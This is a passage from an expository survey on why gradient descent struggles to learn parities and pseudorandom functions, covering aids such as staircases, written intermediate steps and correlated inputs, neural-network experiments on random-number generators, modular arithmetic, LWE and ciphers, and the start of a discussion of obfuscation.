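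Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, argue that the variety of the neurons is the useful resource, since a thousand near-copies provide little more information than one. They measure this variety by effective width, the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs. For fixed k, they predict that learning the parity requires effective width times the number of examples to be about n^(k−1), even though a few neurons can represent the parity once the secret is known. The prediction assumes that training accumulates information about as well as averaging over fresh examples would. In their experiments with k = 3, this product grew roughly as n², as predicted, but the problems were very small, with only 5 to 11 input bits.

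### Repeating examples

When training examples repeat, a network can fit them long before it does well on new inputs. Researchers call this delay grokking, and sparse parities are a standard example. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) traces the delay to gradients that are much larger in some directions than in others. In the paper's simplest model, one feature has variance 1 and another has a tiny variance ε. Gradient descent quickly fits the training data using the larger feature, but takes on the order of 1/ε steps to correct the weight on the smaller one. The paper's method rescales each layer's gradient so that all its main directions advance at the same speed, which makes the delay much shorter on sparse parities. But it still gets information about the secret only through gradients, so the statistical-query bound applies to it under the same conditions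 as to ordinary gradient descent.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that repeating a small data set could take less computation than using a large one on several algorithmic tasks. They attribute this to chance imbalances in small samples, which help the layers grow at suitable rates. For instance, in a sample of 8,000 examples of a parity, a single bit typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the label, though its true correlation is zero.

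In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers. Each parity depends on a secret half of the input bits, so k grows with the input and the parities aren't sparse. The table shows the largest inputs on which each network reliably learned the parity.

| Network | Training examples | Steps, at most | Input bits | Candidate sets |
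|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 8,000 | 10,000 | 16 | 12,870 |
| MLP | 80,000 | 10,000 | 22 | 705,432 |
| Transformer | 8,000 | 10,000 | 16 | 12,870 |
| Transformer | new at every step | 10,000 | 10 | 252 |
| Transformer | 2,400 | 3,000 | 14 | 3,432 |
| Transformer | 240,000 | 300,000 | 20 | 184,756 |

These networks hadn't memorized the function, since the MLP saw only 2% of the about 4.2 million possible 22-bit inputs. The transformer could learn from large data sets but needed more training steps. With 18 input bits and 80,000 examples, it was right on only 50.6% of its training examples after 10,000 steps, but with 100,000 steps it learned the parity perfectly.

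When some labels were wrong, the ranking changed. MLPs tended to memorize the errors, while transformers handled noise better but had more trouble with large parities. Paren warns that the comparison isn't fair, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and the two used different learning rates and regularization.

### The price of another bit

The last two rows of Paren's table give a rough idea of how much training hidden structure requires. With a hundred times as many examples and steps, the transformer went from learning 7 secret bits to learning 10. The majority calculation gives a similar result when the input is fixed at 51 bits. With batches of 1,000 examples, a million steps provide a billion examples, which is more than enough for four secret bits but only about a quarter of what six would require. A billion steps would be enough for eight secret bits but not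 ten.

Real training can do better than this estimate, which assumes that the neuron keeps its starting weights while the evidence builds up. For four secret bits among 31, the calculation gives 3.7 million examples. Barak and colleagues' networks learned four-bit parities on 30 bits within 100,000 steps, even with one example per step, so they needed at most a thirty-seventh as many. If the same reduction held for 51 bits, networks would learn parities of six secret bits in a million steps and ten in a billion. I would therefore estimate four to six bits for a million steps and eight to ten for a billion. The numbers could be lower in practice, since training times grew faster than expected on larger inputs.

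The length of the input also matters. With 101 input bits, a million steps would be enough for four secret bits but not for six, even with the saving. Without the saving, ten secret bits would require around 9 × 10^15 examples.

Gradient descent routinely finds small hidden parities, so the search argument can't rely on it never finding them. Training a thousand times longer should let it find parities with a few more bits. Barak and colleagues suggest that real tasks, such as language and programming, may contain small parity-like problems, though nobody has measured how common they are. Gradient descent still can't feasibly find structure that gives no useful signal until dozens of bits are right at once. A secret of 50 bits among 100 has about 10^29 candidates, and no plausible increase in training would be enough to find it if the data offered no easier intermediate steps.

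## How intermediate steps, starting weights and data order remove the barrier

These results assume that the labels give only the parity, the inputs are independent, uniformly random bits, and training starts from ordinary random weights. Realistic training often meets none of these conditions, and changing one can make a parity over dozens of bits easy to learn.

### Staircases

The parity x₁x₂x₃ and the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ are two possible targets on d input bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Both depend on the same three bits, and the learner has to find out which three of the d bits those are.

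When a neuron's output is a smooth function of its weighted sum, its slope is how fast the output rises with that sum. With the linear loss, gradient descent raises the weight w_i at a rate proportional to the average over inputs of y·x_i times the slope, where y is the label. While the weights are close to zero, the slope is nearly the same for every input.

For the sum, y·x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 1, so w₁ starts growing immediately. The product y·x₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ averages 0, so w₂ doesn't move at first. But once w₁ has grown, the neuron's slope depends on x₁, and the x₁ in y·x₂ no longer averages out. The weight w₂ then grows in proportion to w₁. Similarly, y·x₃ contains x₁x₂, so w₃ grows in proportion to w₁w₂. If all three weights start at zero and we set the constants to 1, then early in training

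w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2, w₃ = t⁴/8.

For the bare parity, y·x₁ = x₂x₃, so w₁ grows in proportion to w₂w₃, and the other two weights follow the same pattern. If all three start at zero, they stay at zero. In practice, starting weights are around 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 bits. The product of two such weights is about 0.01, so each weight at first grows about a hundred times more slowly than w₁ does for the sum.

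Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a general condition. They studied two-layer networks in an idealised limit, with a fixed number of relevant bits and a number of examples proportional to d. SGD can learn a function there only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. Nearly all functions that meet this condition are learnable, but a few are too symmetric. For example, swapping bits 1 and 2 and also bits 3 and 4 leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged, so the weights for bits 3 and 4 stay equal and the network has to weight x₁x₃ and x₁x₄ equally.

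Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the analysis to terms that add several bits at once. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function of d input bits with leap L, or about d steps if L is 1. The table applies this formula to 100 input bits, leaving out constants and logarithms.

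| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 10^18 |
| x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 5 | 10^8 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 1 | 100 |

They prove a version of the conjecture for certain targets on Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network trained one layer at a time. The constants could be large for targets with many relevant bits. Still, in an experiment with 100 input bits, a network with 300 neurons learned a sum of four terms that depend on 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The loss fell in stages as the network learned each term, and the longest stage took roughly d⁴ steps. Learning the 14-bit parity alone would take about 10^26 steps by the formula.

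The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits, but computing the function from those bits can still be difficult. For example, the target x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀ + x₁x₂⋯x₅₀ has a leap of 1 because its single-bit terms reveal all 50 relevant bits. The network still has to learn the parity of all 50, which may be hard for ordinary networks.

### Written steps

A staircase puts the easier terms into the label, but a training set can instead list intermediate results separately. For example, the parity of eight bits takes seven two-bit XORs: four on pairs of input bits, two on pairs of those results, and one for the final answer.

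*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) trains a one-layer transformer to write out such results before its answer, a simple form of chain of thought. Each result is the XOR of two earlier entries, and the network has to learn which two. Its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier entry counts, start equal. A fixed function converts the average of two entries into their product. It maps an average of +1 or −1, which means the entries are equal, to +1, and an average of 0, which means they differ, to −1.

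The gradient for each result contains the product of that result with each pair of earlier entries. For the right pair, this product is 1 on every example. For any other pair, it averages about 1/√m over m examples. Kim and Suzuki prove that somewhat more than d² examples are enough to distinguish the right pairs, so the network can learn any parity in one large gradient step. With 32 secret bits among 64, training has to find the right pair among at most 4,371 for each of 31 results, instead of the right set among 1.8 × 10^18 possible secret sets.

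The one-step proof uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier results as inputs during training. In an experiment with 100,000 examples of this size, a network trained with teacher forcing learned the parity, while one trained only on final answers learned nothing. When a network had to build on its own results, early mistakes spoiled the later steps, and it never predicted the final answer better than chance. It succeeded with a filter that blanked out later results until the network had learned the earlier ones.

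Kim and Suzuki also prove a lower bound on the number of steps needed to train without intermediate results. It holds for any differentiable model and any starting weights if the gradients contain small, worst-case errors. For realistic amounts of data, the gap between the two theorems is narrow. With about d^12 examples, the lower bound is only around d^(1/4) steps, or about three steps for 64 bits. The gap is exponential only when the number of examples is too, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorems of how much the written steps help.

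The written steps can be removed once the network has learned them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a four-layer transformer on a parity of 16 bits out of 30, for which there are about 145 million possible secret sets. Training began with all the intermediate results visible. The researchers then replaced them with zeros, one level of XORs at a time, and each layer of the network learned to compute one level. By the end, the network computed the parity from the input bits alone with 100% accuracy. Its attention weights clearly picked out the right pair of entries for every XOR, so an inspector could read the secret set from them. The researchers had fixed parts of the network to match the levels of XORs, which presumably made the network easier to train and the secret set easier to read.

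*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) gives the network less help. It trains the network on the parity of a short prefix of the input, then on longer and longer prefixes, and lets it develop its own internal representation of each answer. In each phase, the network only has to combine its previous answer with one new bit. The paper reports that this works much better than training on the same sequence of tasks without the internal representations.

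Intermediate results can help even with problems that seem hard for every efficient learner. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that parities with noisy labels become tractable to learn when the examples include a noisy chain of steps. Suppose each written value is the previous one times one more secret bit, with a 10% chance of an error. The product of two neighbouring values then agrees with that secret bit 90% of the time and with any other bit half the time, so the learner can find the secret bit by testing the d bits one by one.

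In all these cases, whoever prepares the data has to know the secret. For example, someone who doesn't know that bits 1 and 4 are in the secret set has no reason to write down their XOR.

### Revealing part of a solution

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has a similar difficulty when only a complete solution earns a reward. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) built a task to isolate this difficulty in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. The model receives 16 random bits. For each one, it must write a bit of its choice, then the parity of all the input bits and chosen bits so far. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct.

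The AdaBack method gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and has it generate the rest. If only the last two bits are missing, a guess succeeds half the time. Trying both values of the free bit can also show that flipping it flips the parity, which makes the rest of the rule easier to learn. AdaBack reveals less of a solution the next time if the model did well on that example, and more if it did badly.

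Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, learned the task this way in under 700 iterations, using 1,024 example solutions. After fine-tuning on those solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning instead, the model earned only the small reward for the correct format. An older method that revealed parts of solutions on a uniform schedule took more than 16,000 iterations to reach 80% of the full reward. AdaBack turns one search with a tiny chance of success into 16 easy ones, but only because the data already contain correct solutions to start from.

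### Inputs that change one bit at a time

Sometimes a learner can find the secret because of the order of the inputs. Suppose each input differs from the previous one in a single random bit. The parity label changes exactly when that bit belongs to the secret set, so the learner can find the set by noting which flips change the label. With 10 secret bits among 100, flipping all 10 at least once takes 293 flips on average.

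*The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) shows that gradient descent can exploit this too. The paper uses a temporal-difference loss, which compares the change in the label between consecutive examples with the change in the network's output. At the start of training, the gradient for each weight adds up the products of the label's change and the corresponding bit's change. For a bit outside the secret set, every product is zero. For a secret bit in a parity of two or more bits, the products are positive and negative equally often, so they also average zero, but random fluctuations push their sum away from zero. After one large batch, the weights on the secret bits therefore stand out from the others.

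The researchers prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn any fixed function of k bits this way if each of those bits has enough influence on the output. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d and exponentially with k.

They also prove a lower bound for noisy SGD with large batches and standard losses that score each example separately, such as squared loss. A large batch covers so much of the random walk that its average is close to what independent examples would give. But for a network with about d neurons and constant gradient precision, the bound requires more than d steps only if the parity has more than six bits and each batch contains more than about d^7 examples, which is 10^14 for 100 input bits.

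With batches of one example, standard losses may not have this problem. In experiments, a four-layer network learned a parity of 5 bits out of 50 from random-walk data with either loss, and squared loss sometimes did better. The network learned essentially nothing from independent examples in the same number of steps. Nobody has explained why squared loss works here.

Biased inputs can also expose a secret. Cornacchia and colleagues point to earlier work that used them in a curriculum, a planned sequence of training data. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 95%, and the secret has 10 bits. Most inputs then contain few −1s, so a −1 in a secret position often flips the usual label. The covariance between a secret bit and the label is about 0.07, compared with zero for the other bits, and around a thousand examples are enough to find all 10 secret bits among 100. Training can then move on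 to uniformly random inputs.

Few natural inputs resemble independent coin tosses. Successive video frames or measurements of a patient are often similar, though they seldom differ by only one bit. Lower bounds for uniformly random inputs are therefore a limited guide to how hard the same function is to learn from natural data.

### Helpful starting weights

For a parity of all the input bits, even the exact distribution of the random starting weights matters. Suppose a neuron has the weights +1, −1, +1 and +1, and m of the four inputs differ in sign from their weights. Its weighted sum is then 4 − 2m. Each mismatch flips the sign of the product of the inputs, so sums of 4, 0 and −4 go with one label, and sums of 2 and −2 with the other. The neuron's sum therefore determines the parity, and the output layer only has to learn which sums go with which label. With Gaussian weights, the sums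 have no such pattern.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that one step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough to learn the full parity if every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. The network needs on the order of d⁴ ReLU neurons, or d² if the neurons' outputs are capped. With more neurons, it can also learn parities that leave out a few bits. It still learns the full parity when Gaussian noise of size up to about 1/d is added to the starting weights. But they also prove that learning fails with ordinary Gaussian starting weights, much as in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem.

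The negative result uses a measure called initial gradient alignment. This is the squared length of the difference between the population gradient for the true labels and the gradient for coin-toss labels, both taken at the starting weights and averaged over random starts. If the alignment is exponentially small, noisy gradient descent stays at chance accuracy for any polynomial number of steps, under some conditions on the network and its starting weights. Unlike the SQ dimension, which describes a whole class of functions, this measure applies to a single function.

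Starting weights of +1 and −1 don't make every large parity easy to learn. When the parity depends on a secret set of 50 bits out of 100, the starting weights are chosen the same way for every position, so the lower bound for the whole class of such parities still applies to noisy gradient descent.

### Pretraining as a starting point

Engineers now often start from a pretrained network, such as a language model trained on a large amount of text. Some of the theorems do not apply in that case, because the starting weights are neither random nor symmetric.

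The bound on how much the population gradient can depend on a secret parity holds for any weights chosen without knowledge of the secret. With large enough batches and coarse enough gradients, a pretrained network therefore has the same trouble learning the parity as a random one. The proofs about ordinary training with smaller batches or finer gradients rely on random starting weights, so they don't cover a network that already contains general-purpose computation. Abbe and Sandon's construction shows that SGD can run Gaussian elimination from some starting weights. No theorem rules out that pretraining produces a network that can do something similar.

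Networks probably don't come to carry out Gaussian elimination through their weight updates, because nothing in ordinary pretraining favours such precise machinery. It is more plausible that a language model does this with examples in its input. Given 100 labelled examples, it can in principle combine them as elimination does, without changing any weights. The statistical-query limit applies to the gradients that train a network, not to what the trained network can compute from a list of examples.

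The evidence on how much pretraining helps is mixed. Llama 3.2 1B failed at Amani and colleagues' task after fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, even though each new parity bit depends on only three earlier ones. But that model is small by current standards. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the language model often found parity rules by proposing programs.

### What could help with a pseudorandom function

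The definition of a secure PRF implies that most of these aids can't help with learning one. A staircase, for example, requires the function to correlate noticeably with at least one small parity. If a PRF on 128 bits had a correlation of 0.01 with any parity of up to three bits, a distinguisher could detect it with a million random inputs, because a random function's correlations with all of these parities on those inputs would almost certainly stay below 0.006.

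The proof that no efficient learner can predict a PRF allows for chosen inputs and any starting weights. Random walks, biased inputs, curricula and pretraining therefore don't help, as long as the pretraining data don't depend on the key. Rewarding the correct final output doesn't help either, because a reward gives the learner no more information than a label does.

Weak PRFs only have to withstand independent random inputs, so they could be learnable from correlated data. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Elbaz and others that, under cryptographic assumptions, learning from random walks is strictly more powerful than learning from independent examples.

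Intermediate values can make a PRF learnable, because the security definition assumes that an observer sees only inputs and outputs. Magen and colleagues studied a single neuron that can learn from complete records of a PRF's computation. Each recorded value serves as a separate label, which lets linear programming find the weights efficiently. They demonstrated the method on an ordinary image classifier instead of a PRF. They trained such a neuron on 4,000 records of the classifier's internal values, and it agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of new images.

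Two records can be enough to compute the tree-based PRF of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali on every input. If one input begins with 0 and the other with 1, the records contain the values of both nodes just below the root, and anyone who knows the generator can compute every node below them.

But as with the leap, one large gap between visible steps is enough to keep the whole function hard to learn. Suppose each record includes only one intermediate value, the one halfway down a tree with 128 levels. This value determines the outputs only for inputs that share the same first 64 bits, which is one input in 1.8 × 10^19. For any other input, the learner would have to predict a new halfway value, which is hard because the top half of the tree is itself a PRF.

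These proofs don't establish how often real training supplies suitable intermediate values, so that remains a matter of judgement. Input-output examples alone supply none, so the values would have to appear elsewhere in the data, or another part of the loss would have to reward the network for computing them. This seems unlikely to happen by accident for a function with a secret key, because the intermediate values depend on the key and people who use such functions try to keep those values hidden. It is more likely for public algorithms such as hash functions, since textbooks and websites publish step-by-step worked examples. A network might also build cryptographic structure gradually if each piece improved its predictions in some other way, but a partly built scrambling function rarely helps predict anything.

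## Experiments on random-number generators, modular arithmetic and hash functions

Computers use many functions whose outputs look random, from random-number generators that take one line of arithmetic to ciphers that have withstood decades of attack. Researchers have trained networks on functions across most of this range. The networks do well when they can learn the hidden structure one piece at a time.

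### Generators that only look random

A linear congruential generator (LCG) calculates each number from the one before it:

next x = a·x + c, modulo m.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then it repeats. Anyone who knows m can calculate a and c from the first three numbers, so LCGs are useless for cryptography. They also contain short patterns. The numbers above alternate between odd and even, and every fourth number (1, 5, 9, 13) has the same remainder when divided by 4. In general, if m is a power of 2 and the sequence takes every value below m, the lowest k bits repeat every 2^k steps.

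Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue such sequences. The test sequences used values of a and c absent from training, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence. For m = 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough. A two-layer network learned m = 2^32 in 22 hours on four A100 processors, and it predicted perfectly once it had seen enough of a sequence. The length required grew roughly as m^(1/4), so increasing m from 2^16 to 2^32 made it about 16 times longer.

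The one-layer network uses the repeating bits. It attends most strongly to the number 2^k places back, for the largest k that fits in the context, and copies that number's lowest k bits. It gets the higher bits from other positions, which it attends to more weakly. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest connection, the network still got the low bits right but got the high ones wrong.

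Sequences whose modulus was absent from training were harder to predict. The task required at least three layers, and the researchers succeeded only with moduli up to 2^16. In one trained network, an attention head picked out the largest numbers so far in the sequence, which give a good estimate of the modulus m. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with half the modulus, the network often predicted numbers below the smaller modulus.

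Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) hide the patterns better than LCGs do. A PCG keeps an LCG's number as a secret internal state and outputs only some of its bits, after shifting, XORing and rotating them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks with up to 52 million weights on up to 5.4 billion numbers from PCGs with 14- to 22-bit states. The networks predicted new sequences with over 90% accuracy after seeing about ½√m outputs, which is 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit one. NumPy, a popular scientific computing library, uses a PCG with a 128-bit state by default. If the formula held for that generator, a network would have to see about 9 × 10^18 outputs to predict it this well. A conventional attack on it needs only 64 outputs and at most about 20,000 hours of processor time, but the attacker has to know the multiplier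 a in advance.

From 20 bits upwards, training from random weights stalled. After 75,000 steps, the network predicted the 640th output correctly only 4% of the time. Training no longer stalled when it started from a network trained on 18-bit states, and mixing in a few sequences from the smaller generator helped further. PCGs rotate bits, and the network groups numbers by how many zeros and runs of zeros they contain when the bits are arranged in a circle. For example, 00010111 and its rotation 10001011 fall in the same group. This grouping is useful for every size of state, and it is part of what carries over from the smaller generator to the larger one. Tao and Barkeshli haven't worked out the rest of the network's method.

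A secure PRF would defeat this whole approach, since practice on other keys doesn't help with a new one.

### Small primes and large primes

Like sparse parities, modular addition is a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new inputs. The network is trained on some of the sums x + y modulo a small prime p and must predict the others. With p = 97, there are only 9,409 sums.

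*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that networks trained on this task develop Fourier circuits, which work rather like a clock. The network represents x by the angle 2πkx/p, for a few whole numbers k. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the reduction modulo p. The network scores each possible answer z with a sum of terms

cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p),

which all equal 1 when z is correct. With a single k and p = 97, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network needs several values of k to separate them clearly. That circuits like this can do modular addition doesn't explain why training finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* looks for the explanation in the statistics of the training data, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the process from the start of training to the finished two-layer network.

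Multiplication by a hidden number looks like a similar task. The learner sees x and a·x modulo p, and must predict the result for new values of x. Algebra solves this from one example. If p = 97 and 5 becomes 3, then a must be 20, because 20 × 5 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. But *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gradient contains very little information about a when p is large. The proof bounds the variance of the population gradient across multipliers, defined as an average squared distance. Relative to the size of the network's own derivatives, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this variance is at most about 1/√p. The paper's measurements at random starting weights suggest that it is closer to 1/p.

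Different multipliers give nearly uncorrelated functions, much as different parities do, so no single gradient can correlate strongly with many of them. The researchers also trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to predict only the last bit of a·x modulo p. They used 5,000 examples, 70% of them for training, and success became less likely as p got longer.

These findings are compatible with grokking, mainly because grokking experiments use a small p. For p = 97, the bound on the variance is about 0.1, which leaves plenty of signal. For a 40-bit prime, it is about one in a million. The theorem also implies that gradient descent needs more than roughly p^(1/6) steps to tell the multipliers apart, which is 2 steps for 97, about 100 for a 40-bit prime and 7 × 10^12 for a 256-bit prime. A network can also see a large share of all the sums modulo 97 and learn a separate representation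 for each number, but neither is possible with a trillion numbers. Ordinary modular addition also has no hidden constant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the LCG results either. Those tests used only sequences that take every value below the modulus m. If m is prime, a sequence can do this only when the multiplier a is 1, so there is no multiplier to find. The moduli in the experiments had small factors, which produce the short repeating patterns that the networks used.

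Modular addition is harder to learn with many terms than with two. With modulus 2, the sum of a hidden subset of the inputs is a parity. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) describes modular addition of many terms as still challenging for deep learning, because the number of examples needed grows with both the modulus q and the number of terms. The paper proposes also training on the sum modulo a larger multiple of q. The total then wraps around less often, which presumably makes the function smoother.

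### Sparse secrets in learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) adds noise to such sums. Each example consists of a list a of n random numbers and the value

b = a·s + e, modulo q,

where s is a secret list, a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries, and e is a small random error. With q = 2, this is learning parity with noise. Kyber, a post-quantum encryption system that the US government has standardized, relies on a variant of LWE.

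SALSA, a series of attacks that began in 2022, trains a transformer to predict b from a. Once the predictions are better than chance, the attacker adds q/2 to one entry of a. The correct b shifts by q/2 if the secret has a 1 in that position and stays the same if it has a 0. The attacker can recover the secret by comparing the network's predictions before and after each change.

The first version of SALSA recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, of which three were 1 and the rest 0. (*NoMod* (2025) puts the limit at four 1s.) There are only 341,376 such secrets of length 128, so an attacker could have tried them all. Later versions recovered longer secrets with more 1s by starting with lattice reduction, a conventional technique that combines examples so that many entries of the vector a become small. When these entries and the secret are both small, their products seldom add up to more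 than q. The answer then depends almost linearly on these entries, and regression can find the corresponding part of the secret. The network is needed mainly to find the 1s in the positions that remain unreduced. By 2023, SALSA could recover secrets with 63 1s among 512 entries.

Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. The table shows the largest secrets they recovered, each with the best of 80 trained models. The last column gives the number of ways to place the unreduced 1s.

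| Entries (n) | Bits in q | Ones in the secret | Unreduced positions | Ones among them | Possible placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 14 | 143 | 5 | 460 million |
| 256 | 20 | 70 | 34 | 8 | 18 million |
| 512 | 28 | 12 | 224 | 5 | 4.5 billion |
| 512 | 41 | 75 | 46 | 7 | 54 million |

There are about 10^91 possible secrets with 75 ones among 512 entries, but in the last row the network only had to help locate seven ones among 46 positions. It ranked the positions by how likely they were to contain a 1, and the attack tried 15,000 combinations after each round of training. Most of the computation went into lattice reduction, which took about 42 million processor-hours across all the data sets. Training one model took about five days on one graphics processor.

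Alfarano and colleagues also tried LWE without lattice reduction, using secrets with 64 entries. A million examples, each used once, were enough to recover secrets with three ones. Secrets with six ones took 50 million examples, each used 20 times. That is a thousand times as much training, while the number of possible secrets grew by a factor of 1,800, from about 42,000 to 75 million. The extra training needed for additional ones is therefore similar to what sparse parities suggest.

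Larger networks didn't help in these tests, but repeating examples did. For one secret with 70 ones, ten times as much training cut the number of combinations the attack had to try by a factor of 5 when each example appeared once, and by about 90 when each appeared 50 times.

A theorem in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) helps explain why the attacks need lattice reduction. If the entries of a and s can be anything below q, the variance of the gradient across secrets is at most around q^(1−n/2), or about 10^−800 at realistic sizes. The bound is weaker when the entries of a come from a narrower range, but with 512 entries all below 4 and Kyber's modulus of 3,329, it is still about 10^−150. Small inputs alone are therefore not enough, and the attacks also need the secret to have small entries, most of them zero.

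*TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) explains that Kyber's secrets, by contrast, have entries from −3 to 3. Only about 31% of the entries are zero, so a secret of length 512 has around 350 nonzero entries. Kyber's modulus is about 12 bits long, and SALSA's best result at that length is recovering a secret with 14 ones among 256 entries. *TAPAS* reports that AI attacks match or beat conventional ones only in certain weakened settings.

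### Ciphers and hash functions

Ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Cryptographers often test attacks on versions with fewer rounds to see how many rounds an attack can handle. In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019), Gohr did this with Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. The network received two encrypted blocks and had to tell whether the original blocks differed in one particular bit or the data were random. This task is much easier than predicting the cipher's output. After training on ten million examples, the network's accuracy was as follows, where guessing would give 50%.

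| Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 93% |
| 6 | 79% |
| 7 | 62% |
| 8 | 51% |

Ordinary training failed on the eight-round problem, so Gohr first trained the network on an easier five-round version. Even with this curriculum, the signal almost disappeared well before the full 22 rounds.

Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, calculated how large a network would have to be to compute Keccak, the function inside the SHA-3 hash standard. They converted small versions of Keccak into circuits of threshold gates and derived formulas for the circuits' size. A circuit with r rounds and a state of 25w bits has 6r + 2 layers, and its widest layer has 275w gates. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds and a 1,600-bit state, so the formulas give 146 layers, with 17,600 gates in the widest layer.

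The width of 17,600 comes from a step that replaces each of the state's 1,600 bits with the XOR of 11 bits, using 11 gates per XOR. Some other steps only move bits, so they add no layers. In the simplest conversion to a transformer, a single token holds all the values and each circuit layer becomes one feed-forward layer, without using attention. The resulting network would be slightly deeper and wider than Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta with 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token.

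A network of realistic size could therefore represent Keccak, but Domunco and colleagues did not train one and leave open whether gradient descent could find the weights. There is good reason to doubt that it could from inputs and outputs alone, because getting one of the 11-bit XORs right presumably gives almost no improvement until the later rounds are right too. The theorem about PRFs doesn't settle the question, since Keccak has no secret key. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) prove a similar result about representation, that transformers can simulate the Mersenne Twister, a common generator that is not secure, if they write out intermediate steps.

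### How much a failed run proves

Later work overcame some of the limits in these experiments. Earlier versions of SALSA couldn't recover secrets with more than three ones in unreduced positions. Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight, mainly with more data, repeated examples and a better regression method. Training on 20-bit PCGs didn't seem to work until Tao and Barkeshli started from a network trained on a smaller generator. A failed run shows only that one training method didn't work with the resources used, and someone may find a better method later.

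A theorem can cover every training recipe of a certain kind, but only when its conditions hold. The result on hidden multipliers rules out very little for a 40-bit prime, and the bound on LWE with uniform secrets doesn't apply to the sparse secrets that SALSA recovers. Experiments are most useful at these intermediate sizes, where the theorems are too weak to determine whether training can succeed.

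All the successes so far are on problems with an easy part. LCGs have low bits that repeat quickly, the recoverable LWE secrets have only a few ones left after lattice reduction, and five rounds of a cipher don't fully mix its input. For a full-strength cipher, a failed training run would add little to the evidence from decades of failed attacks.

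## From functions that cannot be learned to programs that cannot be read

A function can be hard to learn even when its code is clear. For example, the rules of every standard cipher are public, and only the key is secret. Someone inspecting a trained network has nearly the opposite worry, that the network computes something ordinary by a method nobody can follow. Hardness theorems are about functions, so using them to address this worry requires a further argument. Whether that argument holds depends on what obfuscation means.

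### What an obfuscator hides

These two circuits both compute the XOR of bits a and b:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

To hide which of two equivalent programs a programmer wrote, we could replace either one with its table of outputs. If both compute the parity of two bits, the table is 0, 1, 1, 0 in either case, so it doesn't reveal the choice. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, call a standard version like this a canonical form and explain that the table quickly becomes too large to write down as inputs get longer. With 100 input bits, it has 2^100 rows.

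An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, is an efficient randomized algorithm with a weaker guarantee. The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input. And if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell an obfuscated copy of one from an obfuscated copy of the other, even when the tester has both originals. (To obfuscate the XOR circuits, we would first add a gate that does nothing to the smaller one.)

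The guarantee hides which of several equivalent programs was obfuscated, but it doesn't hide the function they compute. Anyone who can run an obfuscated program for a parity can find the secret set by trying each input with a single 1. Cryptographers wanted a stronger guarantee, that the code never reveals more than running it would, but they have proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

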